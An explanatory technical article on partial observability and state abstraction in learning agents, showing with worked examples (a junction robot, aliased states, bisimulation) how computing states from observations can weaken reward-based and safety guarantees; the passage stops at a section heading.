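# Partial observability and state abstraction in learning agents: how computing states from observations affects safety guarantees

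## States, observations and what a safety guarantee says

Partial observability means that an agent must act without observing everything that affects what happens next. An agent is any system that repeatedly takes in information and chooses an action, such as a warehouse robot, an autopilot, or a language model working through a software task. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of proofs that a learning agent will probably end up close to the best possible behaviour, gives two examples. A medical decision-support system receives lab results and symptoms but cannot observe the disease itself, and a dialogue agent receives a user's words but not the intent behind them. Such agents compute a substitute for what they cannot observe, and in doing so they often treat different situations as the same, which researchers call state abstraction. Partial observability and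 state abstraction matter for safety because most mathematical bounds on how often an agent does harm assume that the agent has access to the state of the world.

### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, is mostly based on a model called the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. Each state includes everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next, given the agent's actions. For every state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. The agent also collects a numerical reward at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

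*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses the example of a small office robot. The robot can be in any of five places, and mail is either waiting in the mailroom or not, which makes ten states. Its actions move it one place clockwise or counterclockwise. At every step, new mail arrives with probability 0.2. So if the robot moves while no mail is waiting, it reaches the next place and the mailroom either still has no mail (probability 0.8) or now has some (probability 0.2). A designer might add a reward of one point whenever the robot is in the mailroom while mail is waiting.

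The "Markov" in the name refers to a condition on the transition probabilities. Given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next. Ahilan (2023), in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, writes this Markov property as

P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t) = P(s_(t+1) | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_t)

where s_t is the state at step t and a_t the action. The left side conditions on the present alone, the right side on everything so far, and the two are equal. This is what lets the agent do without a memory. Course notes from McGill University (2026) spell out the consequence: the best policy that looks only at a Markov state does as well as the best policy that looks at the complete past.

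Boutilier and colleagues note that the Markov property belongs to the model, not to the system. A model of a rolling cart that includes only its position lacks the property, because two earlier positions would reveal the speed. Adding the speed to the state restores the property. A designer can nearly always restore it this way, by enlarging the state until it includes whatever information the past would have added. However, enlarging the state does not extend what the agent's sensors can measure.

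### From observations to an agent state

An observation is what the agent receives from its sensors or inputs at one moment. One of the office robot's actions is to check for mail. In the mailroom, its sensor then returns "mail" with probability 0.92 when mail is waiting and 0.05 when the box is empty. Anywhere else, it returns "no mail" whether or not mail is waiting.

Two such robots are away from the mailroom, and both now read "no mail". Three steps ago, one found mail in the box and left it there, while the other found the box empty. Ignoring sensor errors, the first robot's box certainly holds mail, because only a pickup removes it. The second robot's box holds mail with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. These predictions differ although the latest observation is the same, so the observations lack the Markov property that the states have. Researchers model this situation as a partially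 observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only observations of a hidden state that has the Markov property.

What the agent does have is its history, the full sequence of its observations and actions so far:

h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, a_(t−1), o_t)

In general an agent has to base its choice on this whole sequence if it is to do as well as possible, as *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains. But the history grows with every step, and *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) points to the practical trouble that it can get very long. So the agent computes something shorter, the agent state, and acts on that:

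z_t = f(h_t), and then a_t = π(z_t)

where π is the policy. Few agents reread their whole history at every step. Most update the previous agent state with the last action and the new observation:

z_t = u(z_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t)

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, show how the two forms connect. Applying u repeatedly, starting from the first observation, gives a function of the history at each step. The drawback of the recursive form is that once an update drops a fact from z, no later update can recover it unless the sensors supply it again.

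In an MDP, the observation is the state of the world, and the agent state is a copy of the observation. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that textbooks then use a single letter, s, for all three. This shared notation makes it easy to forget that they are separate concepts.

The part of an agent that computes f or u is its state-construction module. Six kinds account for most agents now in use or under study:

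- The simplest module passes on the last observation and forgets the rest, so that z_t = o_t.
- A stack of recent observations keeps a fixed window, say the last four camera frames, sometimes with the actions taken in between.
- A Bayesian filter uses a model of the environment to compute the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history.
- A recurrent network learns the update u from data and carries a vector of numbers forward from step to step.
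- A perception network turns one large observation, such as a camera image, into a few quantities, such as an estimated position.
- A text summary stands in for the older part of a language-model agent's history when the input grows too long, a step that engineers call context compaction.

Real agents combine them. In Murphy's general scheme, an encoder compresses the observation, and an update then merges the result with the agent's prediction from its previous state.

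The modules differ in what determines the contents of z. For a single observation or a stack, the designer determines them by choosing the length of the window. For a filter, they come from the model of the environment. Sinha and Mahajan stress that a filter needs perfect knowledge of how the system behaves, which a learning agent by definition lacks. For the two kinds of network, training determines the contents, under whatever objective the designer chose. A summary contains what a language model wrote during compaction.

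### Four forms of guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, an agent never reaches an unsafe state or does so no more often than a stated limit. To state one, researchers mark a set of states U as unsafe, such as those involving a collision or an overdose. Many also define a safety cost, a signal separate from reward that records harm or a broken rule. In its simplest form, the safety cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to turn unsafe states and safety costs into a constraint, most of which fall under one of four broad forms.

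All four can be compared on the same agent. Suppose that each run lasts 100 steps and that the agent has an accident in one run out of ten. The accident lasts one step and is equally likely at any step of the run. In 1,000 runs the agent has 100 accidents, so the expected cost is 100/1,000, or 0.1 accidents per run, and the risk at any given step is 0.1/100, or 0.001.

| Form of guarantee | Condition on the states s_1, …, s_T of a run | The agent with an accident in one run out of ten |
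|---|---|---|
| Never unsafe | No possible run reaches U | Fails |
| Limited probability | P(s_t is in U for some t) ≤ δ | Fails at δ = 0.05 |
| Limited expected cost | E[c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d | Passes at d = 0.1 |
| Limited risk per step | P(s_t is in U) ≤ ε, for every t | Passes at ε = 0.001 |

The first form is the strictest. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) treats the environment as an opponent that can choose any next state and any observation the rules of the game allow. The controller must stay safe under every sequence of such choices, however unlikely. A limit on probability is weaker and requires only that the whole run stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ. This is probably what most people mean when they ask how safe a machine is. It is also awkward to work with. According to Wachi and colleagues, most earlier research relies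 on approximations or extra assumptions instead of solving such problems directly.

Expected cost is among the most popular forms because it has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so methods for one carry over to the other. That reason has little to do with safety, but a limit on expected cost also limits the probability of an accident. The chance that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual steps, which is the expected number of unsafe steps. An expected-cost limit of 0.1 therefore keeps the probability of an accident at or below 0.1. The agent in the table is exactly at this upper bound. An operator who can accept an accident in only one run out of a thousand has to set the limit at 0.001, a hundred times lower.

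Even this ceiling holds only if every accident counts in full. Many formulations discount later harm by multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 100 counts as 0.37. An agent whose accidents all happen at step 100 could then have an accident in 27% of its runs and still meet a limit of 0.1.

A limit on probability does not limit expected cost either. An agent that enters a danger zone in 5% of runs and stays there for 20 steps each time meets δ = 0.05, but its expected cost is 1.0, ten times the limit in the table. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the two as separate constraints in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They note that a suitable choice of cost can enforce the limit on probability, but that the formulations are not equivalent.

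Limits on risk per step are useful because a controller can check them one decision at a time, but the risk accumulates over a run. If every step carries an independent risk of 0.001, the probability of an accident is 0.095 over 100 steps and 0.63 over 1,000 steps. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) develops one remedy, which is to compute the probability of staying safe over the whole period and have the controller check at each moment that its next action does not push that probability below the tolerated level.

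Guarantees of the same form can still differ in when they apply. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that keep an agent safe during training from those whose proofs cover only the finished policy. Mestres and colleagues prove a guarantee that applies during training. If the initial policy is safe, the constraint violation stays within a small margin across K successive updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the failure probability allowed for each update. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ̄ has to be 0.00001. The margin shrinks as the agent makes more trial runs per update, down to a floor that depends on the bias of its estimates. Mestres and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and acknowledge that some of the theory's assumptions do not hold in those experiments.

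### True states and computed states

The condition in every row of the table concerns the true state s_t, but the policy receives z_t. Boutilier and colleagues note that evaluating an agent's performance generally means looking at the trajectory of actual states, while its policy can depend only on the observable history. If f gives two histories the same agent state, the agent responds to both in the same way, which is harmless only if that response is safe in both. Murphy gives the example of an agent that navigates a maze and sees only what is in front of it. An image of a door could fit many locations, each of which may call for a different action. This is called aliasing. Shields, which are components that remove actions they classify as unsafe before the agent can take them, have the same problem when they work from a computed state.

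In two recent set-ups, an observation does not determine the state. The safety game mentioned above includes a flying robot that must not hit a wall, and its state lists the true altitude, the sensor's reading and the sensor's bias (+1 or −1) as separate variables. A reading of 5 could mean an altitude of 4 or 6, and whether the robot hits the wall depends on the true altitude. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), the agent crosses a grid of 49 cells and receives one of five labels: safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal. The safety cost depends on the cell, but several cells can produce the same label, and the agent never learns for certain which cell it is in.

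A proof about z_t can also cover s_t if it includes a known relation between the two. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) contains a theorem of this type for a controller that acts on an estimated state. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that computes a bound from past estimation errors such that new errors stay within it with probability 1 − α. The controller then treats each obstacle as larger by a margin based on this bound. As long as the errors stay within the bound, the true state clears the real obstacle whenever the estimate clears the enlarged one, so the true state avoids collision over the whole period with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee depends on the error bound, and the usual justification for such bounds requires that errors in use resemble those in the calibration data.

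Many learned agent states come with no such bound. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that plan with a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions from an internal state. The survey distinguishes a state that suffices for the task from one that suffices for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in the variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. Training for reward alone does not penalize the network for discarding that variable.

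Four kinds of evidence, some mathematical and some empirical, help determine how much of a guarantee still holds when z_t replaces s_t. Theorems cover every agent and environment that meet their assumptions, and some prove limits that no method can beat. Computed guarantees come from running a verification algorithm on one model, such as a model of an aircraft that estimates its position with a neural network, and they apply to the real machine only as far as the model matches it. In controlled experiments, researchers change what the agent remembers or perceives, keep everything else fixed and count the failures. Accident reports describe harm in actual use, where conditions are not controlled and a faulty internal state is usually one cause among several.

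## Theorems on learning when observations are treated as states

An agent that keeps only its last observation learns as if that observation were the state. Researchers have known since the 1990s that standard guarantees can fail for such an agent. They have since worked out in some detail what it learns instead, and one small example illustrates most of their results.

### A robot at a junction

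A delivery robot passes one of two signs, A or B, each in half of its runs. It then reaches a junction that looks the same after either sign. After sign A, the left turn is safe and the right turn leads to a flight of stairs. After sign B, the reverse is true. The robot has to turn, and it falls if it turns toward the stairs.

Suppose that the robot acts only on its current observation. At the junction it turns left with some probability p, whichever sign it passed. After A it falls if it turns right, and after B it falls if it turns left, so

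P(fall) = ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½

The p cancels out, so always turning left, always turning right and tossing a coin all lead to a fall in half of the runs, and further training cannot improve on this. A robot that uses one bit of memory to store the sign turns left after A and right after B, and never falls. It meets even the strictest of the four forms of guarantee, while the robot without memory fails all four at any limit below ½.

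The cause is aliasing. The sign still changes the risk of a left turn at the junction, so the observation there lacks the Markov property:

P(fall | junction, left) = ½
P(fall | junction, left, sign A) = 0
P(fall | junction, left, sign B) = 1

### Policies without memory

Merging two states can reduce an agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount, as Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In their example, two hidden states produce the same observation. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The two actions swap effects between the states.

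An agent that knew the state would collect R at every step. A deterministic policy without memory always picks the same action, so it earns R at most once, then stays in the state where that action loses R at every step. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the informed agent's discounted total is 10, and the best deterministic policy without memory gets 1 − 9 = −8. The gap grows in proportion to R, so it has no upper limit.

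Tossing a fair coin at each step gives an expected total of 0 instead of −8. Randomising helps here because it gets the agent out of the state in which the fixed action keeps losing. At the junction, the robot decides only once per run, so it cannot repeat a mistake within a run and randomising makes no difference.

Strict alternation between the two actions does better still, with a total of at least −1 + 9 = 8, but the agent has to keep track of time, which is a form of memory. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, develop this idea into policies that cycle through a fixed number of rules. In one of their examples, the best single deterministic rule based on the current observation scores 4.022, while an agent that works out the hidden state from its history scores 10. A cycle of three rules scores 7.479 and a cycle of nine scores 9.607.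 A longer cycle is not always better, since a cycle of four scores only 6.184.

All of these scores measure reward. Randomising looks less attractive if every −R in the two-state example is an accident. Over 100 steps, the deterministic policy has 99 or 100 accidents and the coin-tossing policy has about 50. But the coin-tossing policy has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding an accident in its first ten steps, so randomising barely helps a designer who must limit the probability of an accident. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) considers only deterministic policies, partly because they suit applications where predictability and safety are essential. Even the best memoryless policy can be hard to find. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that the search is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all large problems.

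### Risk estimates that depend on behaviour

The risk of ½ at the junction depends on how often the robot passes each sign. Suppose these frequencies depend on the robot's route, and on its usual route it passes A in 90% of runs. While learning, it tries both turns and counts the falls. A left turn causes a fall only after B, so the robot learns a 10% risk for turning left and a 90% risk for turning right. It settles on turning left, which exactly meets an expected-cost limit of 0.1 falls per run.

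Then the robot's route changes, perhaps because it has learned a faster way through the building, and it now passes B in 90% of runs. The junction and stairs haven't moved, and the robot still turns left. But the true risk of turning left is now 90%, nine times the learned figure.

The 10% was an accurate average over the training runs. In an MDP, such an average would have stayed valid when the policy changed, because the transition probabilities alone determine the risk of an action in each state. At the aliased junction, the risk of turning left equals the share of visits that follow sign B, which depends on the robot's earlier choices. An update that improves one part of the policy can therefore invalidate the risk estimates for another part. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and Konidaris, 2020) makes this dependence explicit by letting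 the transition probabilities between abstract states vary with the time step and the agent's policy. A designer can fix the averaging weights in advance to get a model that is Markov by construction, but according to the paper, such a model may stop matching the environment once the agent changes its behaviour.

The same averaging occurs in Q-learning, one of the most widely used learning algorithms. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimated total reward for each state and action. After each step it moves one entry a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

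Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α [r + γ max Q(z′, a′) − Q(z, a)]

Here z′ is the next agent state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and α sets the size of the adjustment. In a finite MDP, the table converges to the correct values under any behaviour that keeps trying every action in every state, provided that α shrinks at a suitable rate. Singh and colleagues proved that the table also converges when observations replace states and the agent's behaviour during learning stays fixed. However, the limit is then an average over hidden states. Sinha and colleagues extended the result to other agent states that the agent updates recursively. For a single rule that does not change over time, their limit treats the immediate reward as

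r_μ(z, a) = Σ_s r(s, a) ζ_μ(s | z)

where μ is the behaviour during training and ζ_μ(s | z) is the long-run share of hidden state s among the visits to z. With the safety cost in place of the reward, the formula gives 0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for a left turn at the junction. This is the robot's learned 10% risk. An engineer who saw the estimate settle at 0.1 might take that as a sign that training had succeeded, though the number holds only for the training route.

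Later work brings the theory closer to practice without removing this limitation. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove convergence for a version with regularisation, an extra term that engineers often add to keep the policy exploring. What the algorithm converges to still depends on the behaviour used in training. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves convergence for a related algorithm with arbitrary memory and notes that this does not guarantee a near-optimal policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026), Q-learning has no general guarantee of convergence when, instead of storing values in a table, it estimates them as a weighted sum of features, a much simpler method than a neural network.

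Learning can also reduce performance more than the lack of memory does. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) separates the two losses in a control problem that can be solved exactly. The first is the loss under the best memoryless policy, and the second is the further loss because learning does not find that policy. The second is several times larger, and it grows as the hidden state changes faster, while the first stays nearly flat.

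### When Q-learning still finds the right values

Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal values despite aliasing if any two histories with the same agent state have the same optimal value for each action. What happens next may still differ between the two histories, so the agent state need not be Markov. Majeed and Hutter also assume that rewards are bounded and that the agent can keep reaching every agent state.

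The condition is necessary because the table has a single entry for each agent state and action, which cannot hold two different values. To show that it is sufficient, Majeed and Hutter give every history its own update rule. Under the condition, all these rules have the same fixed point, the optimal values. Each rule also shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, apart from random noise that averages out. The order in which the histories occur therefore does not matter.

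The junction fails this condition because turning left is the best action after A and the worst after B. Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning still converges there under fixed behaviour, but it does not reach the optimal values.

One of Majeed and Hutter's examples suggests how special the harmless cases can be. An agent enters keys, and the environment accepts a correct key with a probability that depends on the share of earlier keys it accepted. The reward for a correct key falls as acceptance becomes more likely, by the amount needed to keep the total value constant. Q-learning learned the right values in their simulations, but only because they had chosen rewards that cancel the effect of the history.

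Equal values do not imply equal risk either. Suppose every rejected key triggers an alarm that counts as a safety cost, and the environment accepts a correct key with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.01 after another. The optimal values would be the same, but the risk of an alarm would be 10% after the first history and 99% after the second. A Q-learning agent could satisfy the theorem and still be unable to tell the two histories apart.

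### Dependent samples

Many guarantees for learning agents rely on a statistical bound. The agent counts how often an action leads to each outcome, and the bound limits how far these frequencies are likely to be from the true probabilities. The usual bounds require independent samples, but *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that samples may not be independent when an agent sees only abstract states.

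Their counterexample has four states and one action. The agent perceives states 1 and 2 both as A, state 3 as B and state 4 as C. State 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.6 and to state 4 with probability 0.4, and for state 2 these probabilities are reversed. State 3 always leads to state 1, and state 4 always leads to state 2.

Starting in state 1, the agent records where it goes each time it leaves A. The first move goes to B with probability 0.6, and the second does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. After a first move to B, the agent always returns to state 1, where it again moves to B with probability 0.6. Both moves therefore go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 if they were independent. The samples are dependent because the first gives information about the agent's hidden state when it makes the second move.

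In their survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), Starre, Loog and Oliehoek point out that one earlier analysis of how to choose between abstractions used a bound for independent samples, even though aliasing can make the samples dependent. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for Q-learning, where standard convergence results are hard to apply because partial observability produces correlated noise in the updates.

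Starre and colleagues repair the argument with martingales, which model a fair game, where the next gain or loss averages zero whatever has happened so far. They subtract from each sample the probability of that outcome in the hidden state the agent was actually in. The remaining error averages zero given everything before it, even though the samples are dependent. Azuma's inequality limits how large the sum of these errors is likely to become.

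The repair requires more data because the new bound contains the factor exp(−Nε²/8), whereas the standard bound for independent samples contains exp(−Nε²/2), where N is the number of samples and ε the permitted error. For three possible outcomes, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the number of samples needed rises from about 960 to about 4,060.

A more serious limitation for safety is that the repaired bound compares the learned model with an average over the hidden states the agent visited, weighted by how often it visited them. In the junction example, the bound would show that 10% is close to the true average for the training route, but not whether it is accurate for the new route.

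To get a guarantee about performance, Starre and colleagues add the condition that merged states behave similarly. Their rewards may differ by at most η_R, and their probabilities of reaching any abstract state by at most η_T. They then prove a guarantee for R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by assuming the highest reward for anything it has not yet tried often enough. Compared with the guarantee without abstraction, the expected return over a horizon of T steps can be lower by

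3 [T η_R + ½T(T − 1) η_T n]

where n is the number of abstract states. With T = 10, n = 5, identical rewards and η_T = 0.01, this penalty is 6.75, although rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to at most 10. So even a difference of one percentage point leaves a weak guarantee. At the junction, a left turn leads to the stairs with probability 0 in one hidden state and 1 in the other. The difference is as large as it can be, and the guarantee is empty.

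### A test for missing memory

A designer usually cannot check for aliasing directly, because that requires access to the hidden states. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that needs only the agent's own value estimates. The test compares two ways of estimating the reward that follows an observation. Monte Carlo estimation averages, across runs, the total reward received after the observation. One-step temporal-difference learning, or TD(0), adds the next reward to the current estimate for the next observation, which is valid only if that next observation contains everything relevant to later rewards.

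The two methods disagree about the junction. Suppose that the signs are again equally frequent, that the robot always turns left, and that both methods estimate the probability of a fall:

| Observation | TD(0) | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Sign A | ½ | 0 |
| Sign B | ½ | 1 |
| Junction | ½ | ½ |

Both signs lead to the same junction, so TD(0) gives them the junction's value. Monte Carlo estimation uses the outcome of each complete run, so it gives the signs different values, because every run with sign A is safe and every run with sign B ends on the stairs.

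A parameter λ connects the two methods, with TD(0) at λ = 0 and Monte Carlo estimation at λ = 1. The lambda discrepancy is the size of the difference between the value estimates Q for two settings of λ:

Λ = ‖Q^(λ₁) − Q^(λ₂)‖

Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP. They also prove that if it is non-zero for at least one policy, it is non-zero for all policies except a set of measure zero, so a policy drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. In a maze much like the junction, where the colour of the starting square shows which way to turn at the end, the discrepancy grew steadily as they blurred the observations.

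If the robot turns left at the junction with probability p, Monte Carlo estimation gives a risk of 1 − p at sign A and p at sign B, while TD(0) still gives ½ at both. The gap is |p − ½|, so the only exceptional policy is p = ½, where the two methods agree. For p = 0.51 the gap is 0.01, and the robot would have to pass each sign about 10,000 times before the gap was twice the standard error of the Monte Carlo estimate. An untrained agent often acts almost at random, so the test may be weakest early in training. The theorems also assume that the value estimates have converged.

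In some environments the test fails for every policy. Allen and colleagues describe one where the agent sees two colours in succession and must go up if they belong to the same family and down if they do not. Neither colour alone shows which choice is right, so the expected return after every observation is zero and the two methods always agree. To fix this, they add a small random memory and repeat the test. In this environment, almost any random one-bit memory revealed the discrepancy.

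The test has two further gaps that matter for safety. If the signs were removed, nothing in the robot's history would indicate which turn is safe. The robot would still fall in half of its runs, but TD(0) and Monte Carlo estimation would now agree on ½ everywhere. The test would miss this problem because it detects missing memory, while this robot needs a better sensor. Allen and colleagues also define the discrepancy for reward only. If the robot earned the same reward for either turn and only the safety cost recorded falls, the discrepancy would be zero even with the signs in place. A designer could run the same calculation on the safety cost, as in the table above.

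The discrepancy can also guide learning. Allen and colleagues trained agents with recurrent networks to reduce it while learning four difficult tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors. These agents earned more reward than agents that had the same kind of memory but not the extra objective, though the experiments did not measure accidents.

### From reward to safety

Negative results about reward often also apply to safety. The calculation at the junction is about falls, and it holds for every learning algorithm and any amount of data. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* contains a similar proof for a flying robot. The robot passes a beacon early on, which it cannot read afterwards, and the sensor's bias determines whether it must later fly through the lower or the upper door. A controller without memory must act the same way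 whichever door is required, so it cannot guarantee safety.

Positive results carry over to safety less well. A policy whose reward is within 0.1 of the best can still let the robot fall in every run if a fall lowers the reward by only 0.1. Convergence theorems also describe only the end of learning, and meeting their conditions can be unsafe. To converge, Q-learning needs the agent to try every action in every agent state infinitely often, so the robot must keep turning towards the stairs.

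Some theorems address safety limits directly. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) proves that if any policy can keep a POMDP safe with a required probability, a policy with finite memory can too. But the memory must contain the information needed to meet the safety limit, which may be more than is needed for reward. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) gives an example in which the agent observes the true state. At each step the agent can wait or attempt to leave its starting point, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. A small share of departures end at an obstacle and the rest at the goal.

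Suppose that share is 1% and the operator tolerates a collision probability of at most 0.9%. A policy that applies the same rule at every step either never tries to leave or eventually leaves with certainty. Leaving with certainty gives a collision probability of 1%, which exceeds the limit, so the only permitted policy of this kind never reaches the goal. A policy that makes 21 attempts and then stops has a collision probability of 0.89% and reaches the goal with probability 0.88. An agent needs only the current state to maximize expected discounted reward in an MDP, but to meet this safety limit and still reach the goal, it also has to count its attempts.

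## Theorems on which abstractions preserve safety

The robot at the junction falls because it merges two situations that need different turns. Many other merges do no harm. A robot that ignores carpet colour loses nothing and learns faster, because what it learns on one carpet applies to all of them. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied which states an agent can merge without loss. Nearly all their results measure the loss in reward, so an abstraction can meet the strictest of their conditions and still hide a danger.

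### Five kinds of state abstraction

Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state abstraction as a function φ that maps every state of the environment to an abstract state, usually from a much smaller set. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier proposals into five types, according to what two states must have in common before φ may merge them. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what an agent can still achieve with each type, either by planning with a known model or by Q-learning:

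| What φ preserves | What merged states must share | Policy from planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The reward of every action and the probability of reaching each abstract state | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| All action values | The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | The value of every action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
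| The best action and its value | A best action with the same value | Optimal | May not converge, but the resulting policy is optimal |
| The best action | A best action | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

The conditions get weaker from top to bottom, so the lower rows allow more merging. Researchers call the equivalence behind the top row bisimulation. Two states s₁ and s₂ are bisimilar if, for every action a and every abstract state x,

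R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)
P(x | s₁, a) = P(x | s₂, a)

where P(x | s, a) is the total probability of moving to any of the states that φ merges into x.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower rows with a small grid. The agent's state includes its position (X, Y), a colour and a counter. The agent can use a step to raise the colour or the counter, but neither helps it reach the goal. The penalty for raising the colour grows with its current value. An abstraction that preserves optimal action values must therefore keep the colour, but it can drop the counter. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both, because the best policy never raises the colour. With ten colours and ten counter values, the number of states at each position falls from 100 to 10 and then to 1. An abstraction that preserves only the best action also drops Y. It merges cells at different distances from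 the goal, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

The abstraction in the fourth row preserves the best action and its value, but it already carries a risk. Suppose an action is never the best one, but is harmless in one state and disastrous in another. The abstraction may merge these states. A fully trained agent would never take the action, but an agent that is still exploring would, and a shield must be based on how dangerous the action is in each state.

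### Exact for reward, wrong for safety

Moving up to the top row does not remove the problem, because bisimulation compares states by their rewards. At the junction, suppose that both turns earn the same delivery reward of 1 and that only the safety cost records a fall. Let the true state include the sign that the robot passed. The largest merge that bisimulation allows then follows in three steps:

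1. After the turn the run ends, and no further reward follows whether the robot is in the corridor or on the stairs. These two end states merge.
2. At the junction, either turn earns 1 and leads to the merged end state, whichever sign came before. The two junction states merge.
3. Both signs earn nothing and lead to the merged junction state. The two sign states merge.

The state now records only how far the run has progressed. It predicts rewards perfectly, and Q-learning on it converges to a policy that earns the maximum of 1 in every run. But when the signs are equally frequent, that policy also falls in half of all runs.

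If the definition also includes the safety cost, merged states must satisfy C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a) as well. A left turn at the junction has a safety cost of 0 after A and 1 after B, so the two junction states cannot be merged. The two sign states cannot be merged either, because they now lead to different abstract states, even though nothing dangerous can happen at a sign. A robot that updates its agent state step by step needs the sign states kept separate, because it cannot recover the sign later.

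A designer might prefer to subtract a penalty from the reward for each fall. Any penalty above zero makes exact bisimulation separate the two junction states. But bisimulation can still merge a safe situation with one that causes an accident if their net rewards are equal. For example, a safe situation might give a reward of 1, while another gives a reward of 2 and causes an accident with a penalty of 1, so the net reward is 1 in both.

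Small penalties also disappear in approximate abstractions, which merge states that differ only slightly. Abel's main theorem covers abstractions that merge two states only if some chosen function f, such as an action value, differs between them by at most ε. For suitable choices of f, the loss in value is at most ε times a constant. If a fall reduces reward by 0.05 and ε is also 0.05, the abstraction may merge the junction states. The robot then loses an average of 0.025 of reward per run, well within the theorem's bound, but still falls in half of its runs.

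Abstractions that preserve values can merge states where the same action has opposite effects. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) describes a nearly symmetrical grid in which merging each cell with its mirror image removes about half of the cells. The paper then swaps the effects of "up" and "down" in one cell. The cells above and below it have values of 3.74 and 3.01, and adjusting the rewards by 0.73γ offsets the difference. The action values stay the same, so the merge still gives near-optimal reward. But if one of the neighbouring cells were dangerous, the abstraction would no longer show which action leads there.

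### A condition for preserving safety

Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, state a condition that involves the safety cost and leaves out the reward. An abstraction may merge two states only if, for every action a and abstract state x,

C(s₁, a) = C(s₂, a)
P(x | s₁, a) = P(x | s₂, a)

Under this condition, a policy that acts on the abstract state has the same expected cost in the abstract model as in the real environment. Every sequence of costs also has the same probability in both, because the abstract state has the Markov property and determines the cost of each action. If the cost is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, a guarantee of any of the four forms that holds in the model also holds in the real environment.

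An abstraction that is exact for safety can be wrong for reward. In one of Simão and colleagues' problems, the agent moves to state 1 with probability 0.9 and to state 2 with probability 0.1, then takes one of two actions. Action a costs 1 in both states, and action b costs nothing. Only action a earns a reward of 1 in state 1, and only action b does in state 2. The limit on expected cost is 0.1.

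Both states have the same costs, so the safety condition allows the agent to merge the states. It must then choose a with the same probability in both, at most 0.1, so its highest expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that can distinguish the states always chooses b in state 2 and chooses a in state 1 with probability 0.1/0.9. It earns 0.20 at the same expected cost of 0.1.

### Learning with a known safety model

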